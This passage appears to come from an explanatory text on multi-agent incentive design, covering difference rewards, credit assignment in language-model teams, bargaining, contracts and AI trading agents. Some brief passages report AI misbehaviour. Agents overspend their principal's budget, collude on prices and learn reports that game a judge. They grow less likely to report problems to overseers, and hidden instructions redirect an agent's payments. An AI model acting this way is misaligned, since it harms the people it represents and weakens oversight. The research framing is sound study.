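For the two cars, let G be the sum of their utilities. If both take the motorway (A), G is 6, and it would also be 6 if either car were absent, so each earns 0. If Car 1 moves to the beach road (B), G rises to 8, and Car 1 earns 2.

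| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 0, 0 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria are now the two outcomes in which the cars take different roads, which are also the best for the group. It is no longer an equilibrium for both cars to take the motorway.

But a factored reward doesn't always lead to the best outcome. Suppose G is the passengers' total utility instead. It is 10 if Car 1 takes the beach road and Car 2 the motorway, but only 6 the other way round. If the cars start the wrong way round, the total would fall to 3 if only Car 1 switched, and to 5 if only Car 2 did. So neither car moves, although swapping roads would add 4.

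### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide when to visit a bar. Each week, 60 agents choose among seven plans for which nights to attend. A night with *y* visitors adds

y × e^(−y/c)

to the group's total. This is highest when *y* equals *c*, so a night can be too quiet or too crowded.

In the simplest version, each agent attends one night and *c* is 3. The best arrangement sends three agents to each of six nights and the other 42 to the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. An even spread gives about half as much in total. The difference reward makes the lopsided arrangement stable. An agent in the crowd of 42 earns about 0, because the night would be worth almost nothing without it too. If it switched to a night with three agents, it would earn −0.05.

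The agents learned by trial and error. Each estimated every plan's reward from past weeks, giving recent weeks more weight, and tended to choose plans with higher estimates. Wolpert and Tumer compared the group's total with three difference rewards that used different defaults. They used the best learning settings for each reward and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Reward | Default action | Result |
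|---|---|---|
| Group's total | None | Poor in every version, and worse when agents attended more nights |
| Difference | Staying at home | Good, with a slight decline when agents attended more nights |
| Difference | Attending every night | Poor when agents attended few nights, among the best when they attended six |
| Difference | Attending a fraction of every night | Good in every version |

The most successful default is an action that no agent can take. It works because it is close to the agent's average action, so subtracting its result removes more of the noise. But it requires attendance figures for all seven nights, whereas a default of staying at home requires them only for the nights the agent attended. Needing less data may be worth a small loss in performance.

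In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents. The group's total was an adequate reward in small populations but became less useful as the population grew, while population size affected the difference rewards much less. The bar problem suits their method, though, because they know the formula for the total and an extra visitor directly changes only the nights it attends. If an agent's action also changes what the others do next, the designer has to estimate those effects too.

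### Potential games and the price of anarchy

In an exact potential game, a single function changes by the same amount as any agent's reward when that agent alone changes its action. With difference rewards, this function is the group's total. If agents take turns and move only when they gain, the total rises with every move. Because there are finitely many outcomes, the agents must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. This result depends on taking turns, because two cars that leave the motorway at the same moment will both end up on the beach road.

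The price of anarchy is the group's welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare, so its highest possible value is 1. For the cars with their original objectives, it is 6/8 = 0.75. Difference rewards raise it to 1 if we ignore equilibria in which cars choose at random. When G is the passengers' total, the price of anarchy is 6/10 = 0.6.

Designers often don't know exactly which problem their agents will face, so they look for a guarantee that covers a whole class of problems. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that choose among resources, such as drones choosing which sites to photograph. A resource of value *v* adds v × w(j) to the group's total when *j* agents choose it, and each of those agents receives v × f(j). The function *w* describes the problem, and the designer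 chooses *f*. Two common choices are

marginal contribution: f(j) = w(j) − w(j − 1)

equal share: f(j) = w(j) / j

Marginal contribution is the difference reward with the agent's absence as the default. Equal share divides the value of a resource equally among the agents that choose it. These games have a potential function for any *f*, so agents that take turns revising their choices will reach an equilibrium. However, the potential may not be the group's total.

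### Guarantees for covering problems

In a covering problem, a resource counts only once, however many agents choose it. For example, when drones photograph sites, a second photograph of the same site adds nothing. A drone rewarded for its marginal contribution therefore receives the full value of a site if it is the only drone there, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose Drone 1 can photograph site X, worth 1.01, or site Y, worth 1. Drone 2 can photograph X or a worthless site, Z. The best total is 2.01, with Drone 1 at Y and Drone 2 at X. But if Drone 1 is at X and Drone 2 is at Z, neither gains by moving. Drone 1 would lose 0.01, and Drone 2 would earn nothing at a site that Drone 1 already covers. The total is then 1.01, about half the best total.

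When each drone's objective is its marginal contribution, any equilibrium achieves at least half the value of the best assignment. To see why, consider the sites that the best assignment covers and the equilibrium misses. If a drone switched to its part of the best assignment, it would contribute at least the full value of the missed sites there. No drone gains by switching, so each must already contribute at least that much. Each site counts toward at most one drone's marginal contribution, so these contributions add up to no more than the equilibrium's total value. The missed sites are therefore worth no more than that total, and the best assignment is worth at most twice that total.

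Equal share solves the problem at site X. Drone 2 would earn half of X's value by joining Drone 1, and Drone 1 would then leave for Y. But equal share can also keep too many drones together. If ten drones share a site worth 10, each earns 1, and none gains by moving alone to an empty site worth 1. The total is 10, but it would be 19 if nine of them moved to separate sites worth 1 each. With *n* drones, equal share guarantees at least n/(2n − 1) of the best possible total, a fraction that approaches 1/2 as *n* grows.

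The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) reports that an optimised rule guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) for any number of agents. For problems with diminishing returns, this matches the best general guarantee for fast centralised algorithms. The table shows what each drone earns from a site worth 1 under the optimised rule for very large groups.

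| Rule | One drone | Two drones | Three drones | Guarantee in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal share | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Optimised rule | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The optimised rule is not factored, because when Drone 2 joins Drone 1 at X, Drone 2's reward rises but the group's total doesn't. Yet this move makes Drone 1 leave for Y, so requiring every private objective to be factored can rule out better designs.

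However, *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) finds a trade-off between the quality of the worst equilibrium and that of the best. Suppose Drone 2 can photograph only X, now worth 10, while Drone 1 can choose X or Y, now worth 4. If Drone 1's reward is its marginal contribution, it chooses Y, for a total of 14. Under the optimised rule, Drone 1 receives about 4.2 for sharing X, so it chooses X and the total is only 10.

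These guarantees describe worst cases, and typical results may be much better. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles chose targets and each had an 80% chance of success. The worst equilibrium they found had 71.5% of the best possible welfare with marginal contribution (compared with a guarantee of 55.6%), 74.4% with equal share (guarantee 56.8%) and 80.2% with the optimised rule (guarantee 68.8%).

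### Agents that cannot all observe one another

The rules above assume that every agent can see how many others have chosen the same resource. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, calculate what happens when some agents can't. They consider only games that have an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, since some combinations of rules and missing links have no such equilibrium.

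In covering problems, one agent being unable to observe another is enough to lower the best possible guarantee from 1 − 1/e to 1/2. In the first drone example, the optimised reward rule worked because Drone 1 left X when Drone 2 arrived. If Drone 1 can't see Drone 2, it stays, and no reward rule can help, because its reward can't depend on something it doesn't observe.

Marginal contribution still guarantees 1/2 when more links are missing, as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other. The guarantee falls further when neither agent in a pair can see the other. If *k* of *n* agents can see nobody, it is at most the larger of 1/(1 + *k*) and 1/*n*. With three such agents out of 15, it is at most 1/4. Marginal contribution achieves this limit if the other agents can see at least one of the three.

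When agents are instead worth more together than apart, Singh and Brown prove that no rule can guarantee more than n/w(n). They also prove that a rule requiring no communication achieves this guarantee, whatever the agents can see. This rule rewards an agent with the basic value of a resource, regardless of what the other agents do.

For example, two robots can each do a separate job worth 1 or work on a crate, which is worth 1 if one robot works on it and 4 if both do. If both do their separate jobs, the total is 2 when it could be 4. The crate has the same basic value as a robot's current job and nobody is working on it, so no rule of this kind gives either robot a reason to move there first, even if it can see the other robot.

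Communication can still help, because two robots that could agree to move together would get 4. The theorem covers only agents that respond individually to fixed rewards. The guarantee can also be very weak. If *w*(*j*) is *j*², ten agents are guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible welfare.

Singh and Brown also tested rules numerically on problems with diminishing returns. The best rule for agents that can all see one another remained close to optimal when some could no longer see the rest. A designer may therefore not need to predict which links will fail.

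### Credit in teams of language models

Developers often train teams of language models by giving every agent the same reward for the final answer. This reward is again the group's total, and it has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that a run of Kimi's Agent Swarm can involve up to 1,500 coordinated steps. If every step gets equal credit, a message that decides the outcome gets no more than a routine one. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" in such teams, though it attributes the problem to the structure of the training loss.

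*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a pair of agents. A "Thinker" writes out its reasoning, and a "Solver" uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's result minus the Solver's result working alone. The Solver needs a different reward because there would be no answer without the Solver.

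Compared with a shared reward, this method raised four models' scores on a 500-problem test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On a 40-problem test, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points, but the fourth fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward. These results are weak evidence that it helps much.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner assigns work to subagents. It is named after the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Computing that average would take far too many runs, so SHARP removes one subagent at a time, which amounts to a difference reward. It also adds a shared reward and a reward for using tools correctly. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for a method that gave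 every agent the same reward. The share of subagents that did harm fell from 5.5% to 4.4%.

Removing an agent can also change how the others behave, because those that normally read its messages now receive something they would never otherwise see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this can bias the measurement in a way that extra runs don't reduce. Their method, C3, instead replaces a single message. It returns to the point where an agent wrote the message, samples some alternatives, and has the rest of the team finish the task several times with each. If one message leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and the only alternative does so in one out of four, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

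Chen and colleagues compared C3's ranking of messages in a team of two agents with a ranking based on 16 fresh runs per message. The correlation was 0.69 for C3 but only 0.29 for a model trained to predict each message's value. Two sets of 16 runs correlated at 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation that could be expected. Training with C3 gave 82.8% on the same 500-problem test, compared with 74.5% for training with a shared score. When they allowed longer answers, C3 improved on the untrained model by only 2.3 points on average across four tests.

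C3 was much less informative in longer chains. Chen and colleagues checked whether two halves of the data gave the same ranking of alternatives for the team's first message. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It was so low with ten because the choice of first message made almost no difference.

C3 also requires a record of everything that affects the rest of the run. An agent that has emailed a customer can't go back and try another message. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that re-running altered systems becomes expensive and unstable in large workflows.

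A language model can also judge each agent's contribution. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the main agent's training depends on the final answer, while a judge estimates how much each subagent's report contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method in which a language model writes the program that distributes the credit. These methods can avoid repeated runs, but the reward is factored only if the judge is right. If it is wrong, agents may learn to write reports that score highly without helping the team.

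Individual credit may not be necessary in small teams. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all running on one model, and gave every agent the same reward. The organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, though this doesn't show whether individual credit would have worked better. The result is consistent with Wolpert and Tumer's finding that a shared reward can work in small groups. Large batches of runs probably also helped by averaging out some of the noise. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, trained only the agent in charge and froze the others, partly because it was unclear how to divide the credit.

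### Whose objective, and whose agents

All these methods need someone to supply the collective objective. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a national economy has no objective of its own. An observer could choose gross domestic product, but arrangements that raise one measure can lower another.

Good private rewards also spread any error in the collective objective to every agent. For example, difference rewards based on the cars' utilities could lead to either way of splitting up, including the one that is worse for the passengers.

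*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of score affects what a team reports. Suppose agents search documents and submit claims. If the score counts only the share of true findings that the team reports, submitting any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so every agent has a reason to submit guesses. If a false claim instead subtracts *c* times as many points as a true one adds, a claim is worth submitting only if its probability of being true is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 75% when *c* is 3.

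An objective can also leave out something important. As training went on, Zarov and colleagues' agents still refused almost all harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded such reports, although they did not test this explanation separately.

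Finally, the agents have to accept the rewards they are given. Wolpert and Tumer assume that the designer controls an agent's entire "psychology", which removes the need for mechanisms that reward honesty. This is reasonable for a company's own robots, but the two cars may have different owners. Suppose each owner wants a high utility for their own car and can give it either the difference reward or its original, selfish objective. If both choose the difference reward, one car gets a utility of 6 and the other 2, or 4 on average if each is equally likely to get the motorway. If only one owner chooses the selfish objective, their car always gets 6, because the other car gives way and gets 2. If both choose it, each car gets 3. Each owner therefore does better with a selfish car whatever the other chooses, and both cars end up on the motorway again.

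## Bargains, contracts and markets between agents

A company can choose the objectives of its own robots, but agents with different owners usually keep their own principals' goals. They can still improve the joint result by making a deal. Suppose two cars can each take a motorway or a beach road, and their utilities are amounts of money, so one car can pay the other. If both take the motorway, each gets 3. If they split up, the one on the motorway gets 6 and the one on the beach road gets 2. If the car on the motorway then pays the other more than 1 but less than 3, both end up with more than 3.

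### The Nash bargaining solution

Every payment in that range is Pareto-optimal, so the cars still have to agree on a price. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if talks fail. For a payment of *p*, the product is (6 − p − 3) × (2 + p − 3), or (3 − p)(p − 1). It is highest when *p* is 2, which gives each car 4.

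Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Measuring either side's utility on a different scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

The proof assumes that the parties can also toss a coin between any two agreements. By the third condition, we can rescale utilities so that each side gets 0 if talks fail and 1 from the agreement with the highest product. No agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an agreement with the one at 1 and 1 would give a higher product. Suppose that every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were possible. Both sides would be in identical positions, so the first two conditions would give them 1 each.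 By the fourth condition, they still get 1 each when we remove the imaginary options.

The fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose Ann and Ben get nothing if talks fail. They can have 0.75 each, or one can have 1 and the other nothing. The Nash solution is 0.75 each. A new option then gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.7. The product of their payoffs is higher there, so the Nash solution moves to it and Ben drops to 0.7, even though the new option only added to what he could have had. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which would raise both to about 0.77.

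The agreement depends heavily on what each side gets if talks fail. When the parties can pay each other, each receives its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose Car 1 can threaten to block the junction that leads to both roads, and blocking it would leave Car 1 with 2 and Car 2 with nothing. The deal is still worth 8 in total, so it adds 6, and Car 1 now gets 2 + 3 = 5 while Car 2 gets 3. The threat works only if Car 2 believes it, and carrying it out would hurt Car 1 too.

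Patience also matters. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two sides that take turns to make offers while delay reduces the value of a deal. If each round of delay multiplies its value by δ₁ for the side that makes the first offer and by δ₂ for the other, the first side gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

and they agree at once. With δ₁ at 0.9 and δ₂ at 0.8, the first side gets 71%. If we swap the two figures, it gets only 36%. When both are equally patient and the rounds are very short, the shares approach one half, as in the Nash solution.

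### Contracts between learning agents

A car could promise to give another car some of its reward and then break the promise. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that can make binding contracts. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents according to their actions, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward they get for it. For example, the cars could agree that a car with the motorway to itself transfers a reward of 2 to the other.

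| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

A car on the beach road no longer gains by joining the other car on the motorway. The cars still have to work out which of them goes where, so a better contract would assign one car to the beach road and fine it for doing anything else.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent can propose any contract and everyone can observe everything, agents that rule out empty threats will always achieve the highest possible total reward. The other agents accept a contract only if they get at least what they would get by refusing, so the proposer can keep at most the highest possible total minus those amounts. It can get this much by prescribing the actions that maximize the total and heavily fining anyone who deviates, so it wants the total to be as high as possible.

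The proposer also keeps the whole gain. If Car 1 makes the offer, it pays only 1, so it gets 5 and Car 2 gets 3, the same as Car 2 would get without a deal. Limiting payments could make the result fairer but might lower the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts can also lower it, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's.

The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four or eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if some agent removes waste from a river, which earns nothing. The contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 for every moment of delay, while the cars ahead of it lose only 1. The ambulance can pay them to let it through.

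Agents with contracts achieved higher totals than selfish agents in almost every case. They also did better than agents that could make gifts, because an unpromised gift gives the recipient no reason to help first. In the three more complex games, contracts usually matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise the total. The controller has to consider every combination of actions, and these grow exponentially with the number of agents. The exception was a harvesting game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly competed.

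To do this well in complex games, the agents first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each was worth. They then learned which ones to propose and accept. The researchers had designed the contracts by hand, so the agents only had to choose one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste. The simulation collected every payment automatically, whereas real agents need somebody to detect and punish breaches.

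### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is free of obstacles, the parties will reach an efficient result whoever has the legal right to decide. Suppose a firm's vans save £50 a day by using a residential street, and the noise costs the residents £80. If the residents can forbid the vans, the firm can't offer them enough to change their minds. If the firm has the right to use the street, the residents can pay it £65 to stay away. The vans stay away in both cases, but the residents pay only if the firm has the right.

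This requires clear rights, knowledge of what each side stands to gain or lose, negligible bargaining costs and a way to enforce the deal. The residents must also be able to afford the payment. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, so he concluded that it matters how the law assigns rights.

AI agents could reduce some bargaining costs. If 100 residents each lose 80p a day, contacting them all may cost more than it is worth, but their agents could do it almost for free. Each resident would still rather let the others pay. A contract that needed everyone's consent would prevent this but let any one resident hold out for better terms.

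### A buyer and a seller with private values

Another obstacle is that people don't know how much a deal is worth to the other side. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this can prevent some worthwhile trades under any bargaining procedure.

Suppose an item is worth *s* to its seller and *b* to a buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. They should trade whenever *b* is higher than *s*, which would produce an average gain of 1/6. No procedure can achieve this if honesty is best for both sides, neither expects to lose by taking part, and nobody else adds money.

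To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. A buyer with value *b* would trade with probability *b*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. Buyers can pretend the item is worth slightly less to them, so to keep them honest, their expected gain must grow with *b* at a rate equal to their chance of trading. It must therefore be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade produces an average gain of only 1/6.

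Under the best honest procedure, trade happens only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. This occurs 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the missing trades are the least valuable, so the average gain is 9/64, or 84% of the ideal.

Sealed offers can also prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, and a seller who values it at s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4. If b is 0.6 and s is 0.4, the buyer offers about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

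More intelligent agents can't avoid this loss, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. But the loss disappears if everyone knows that the item is worth more to the buyer, since both sides will then accept a fixed price between the seller's range of possible values and the buyer's. The loss also shrinks rapidly as a market gains buyers and sellers, because each person's offer then has less effect on the price.

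Agents may also fail to trade because they estimate an item's value differently. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that this can happen even if both follow the same fairness rule. Suppose an item costs the seller £40 and both agents want to split the gain equally. The seller's agent thinks the item is worth £100 to the buyer, so it asks for £70. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth £70 and will pay only £55. Proof that the seller's agent is following the rule won't help, because the agents disagree about the value.

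In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a way to make sharing information safer. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could exploit that knowledge. Once they have signed a deal, the buyer can reveal the deadline at little risk, and may learn that the seller also wants a quick sale.

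In one experiment, 344 people negotiated the sale of a fictional domain in pairs. In half of the conditions, a confidential assistant running on GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side separately and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time, and people with the assistant rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without it. The new agreements rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. In a previous study without language models, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them.

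The method can't help when the parties never reached a deal, which is the case Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns. People who expect a second round may also bargain differently in the first.

### Agents that trade for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers it received. An order that met all of the customer's requirements was worth twice the average price, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers measured success by the order's value minus its price.

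GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search always returned the three best matches. The agents did worse with an ordinary search, and raising the number of results from three to 100 lowered customers' welfare further, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One reason may be that the agents hardly compared offers. In tests with three equally good businesses, they chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A business with such customers would gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices. Some agents were also easy to deceive. Hidden instructions in a business's description could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

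In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting them. In one deal, an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment, suggests that its agents traded well but that the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange and talked to an agent for five minutes about what they liked to read. The agent's ranking of ten books then matched the employee's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

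### Whether stronger agents get better terms

Project Deal ran its market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave each person an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In different runs, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

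People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic trading with colleagues, so we can't assume strangers would get similar results.

Other studies also find that stronger agents have an advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. One agent also spent $900 on a phone despite its principal's $500 budget. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a business for a year, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81% of the available bargaining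 range with suppliers, while Kimi K2.6 captured 60%.

But a model's developer can matter more than its general ability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got more, as in Project Deal. But the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other developers' models.

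Ability had a clearer effect on how much value the agents created. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Across all models, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took about three rounds rather than the 1.25 that theory predicted. At the costs of delay that Liang and Xu assumed, this wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

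As Rubinstein's formula suggests, patience had the greatest effect on how the agents divided the gains, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A firm can tell its agent to act patiently even if delay is expensive. If both sides do this, they may cancel out each other's advantage and waste more time.

Telling an agent to negotiate in a particular style can also affect its results. An international competition run by MIT involved more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that agents told to be warm were more successful overall, while dominant ones claimed more value when they reached a deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), specialised statistical agents bargained aggressively and gained more than the 216 human players and the language models, but the other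 players often rejected their offers.

### Virtual agent economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider what happens when such trading becomes common. They classify agent economies by whether they arise deliberately or by accident, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside and outside affect each other. They expect the accidental emergence of a large, permeable economy where a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. No firm or government can prevent this alone, because permeability depends on what all of them do.

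One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and supervise its exchange into ordinary money, to limit the damage from a crash. Some risk remains because a completely sealed economy would be useless.

They also propose giving every user the same amount of this currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. This builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction, after which nobody should prefer someone else's purchases and remaining money to their own. Suppose Ann and Ben start with 100 credits each and want the same hotel room, and Ben's agent pays Ann's agent 30 credits to let Ben have it. Ignoring the price of the room, Ben then has the room and 70 credits, while Ann has 130 credits. Neither envies the other if the room is worth at most 60 credits to Ann and at least 60 to Ben.

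Users would have to prove that they are unique human beings so that no one could claim several allowances. Cryptography could also let an agent prove that it can afford something without revealing its whole budget. This would protect buyers from some exploitation, but it wouldn't reveal what the item is worth to them, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem would remain.

A third proposal is a "mission economy", in which agents earn currency by contributing to a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university's energy supply. Somebody still has to choose the mission, and the researchers acknowledge that progress towards one goal can harm another.

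### Wealth, outsiders and collusion

Bargaining tends to favour those who need a deal least. Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 but get nothing if they disagree. Ben values every pound equally, but Ann is poor and the first few pounds matter most to her, so her utility is the square root of what she gets. The Nash solution gives her about £33. One reply is that the solution describes what two sides might accept, which need not be fair. Society can redistribute money beforehand, as in the proposal for equal allowances.

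Equal money would not be enough, though. Everyone in Project Deal had $100, and those with weaker agents still did worse. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and that of people who have no agent. Giving everyone an equally capable agent would help, as might a mediator that serves both sides. Developers could also limit how hard their agents bargain. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side.

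Deals can also harm people who take no part in them. If a car on the beach road harms the residents there by 3, paying it to take that road raises the cars' total from 6 to 8 but lowers the combined total for cars and residents from 6 to 5. The usual remedy is to give the residents a right to compensation or to tax the car for the harm. Either would make the cars take the residents into account, but a court or government would have to estimate the damage.

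The right to be paid for stopping a harm can encourage threats. If residents will pay £65 to keep the firm's vans away, the firm has a reason to send the vans even when the short cut saves it nothing. Giving the residents the right to forbid the vans removes this incentive. Where the law doesn't help, an agent can commit to never paying, which makes a threat pointless if the other side knows about the commitment.

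Contracts can help sellers collude as easily as they help cars share a road. Two sellers could agree to fine whichever of them cuts its price, and by Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem they would maximise their joint profit at their customers' expense. Courts can refuse to enforce such contracts, but the sellers in Anthropic's earlier experiment matched one another's prices without a contract or a private channel. A new seller could still win customers by undercutting colluding sellers, provided that the customers' agents compare prices. The agents in Magentic Marketplace usually took the first offer, so a new seller there would have had little reason to charge less.

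## Rules, monitoring and sanctions among agents

A contract does little good unless somebody notices breaches and penalizes them. An institution, a set of rules with ways of monitoring and enforcing them, can do this for a whole group. It changes what agents get for their actions without changing their goals, so it can work even on agents whose owners would refuse to redesign them.

### Repeated dealings

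Agents can sometimes enforce a rule themselves by refusing to cooperate with cheats. Suppose agents for two firms trade every week. Each earns 3 if both deliver what they promised and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In any single week, an agent earns more by cheating, whatever the other agent does.

Now suppose each agent delivers until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let δ be how much next week's earnings count compared with this week's, from 0 to 1. If both always deliver, each expects

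3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later week:

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Delivering is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ ½. This means a payoff in the next round must count for at least half as much as the same payoff now. If the victim notices cheating only with probability *p*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + p), so the threshold is two thirds when *p* is one half.

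The value of δ depends on both patience and the chance that the relationship continues. If the agents know which week will be the last, neither has a reason to deliver in that week, so neither has a reason to deliver in the week before, and so on back to the start. Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents that expect each other to cheat will keep cheating indefinitely.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games of this general kind. The models consistently defected when they played only once. Repetition helped, but much less when the models faced varied partners. Contracts and mediators worked best. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that older Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when a game had no fixed end. But they didn't start defecting in an announced final round, so they apparently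 weren't working backwards from the end as the theory assumes.

In a large group, refusing to cooperate punishes the innocent along with the offender. If one robot takes too much from a shared battery store, the others can't retaliate by taking more without hurting one another. They need a penalty that targets the robot responsible.

### When a fine deters

Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, a monitor catches it with probability *p*, and the fine is *S*. If the agent cares only about its average earnings, the fine deters it when

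p × S > g

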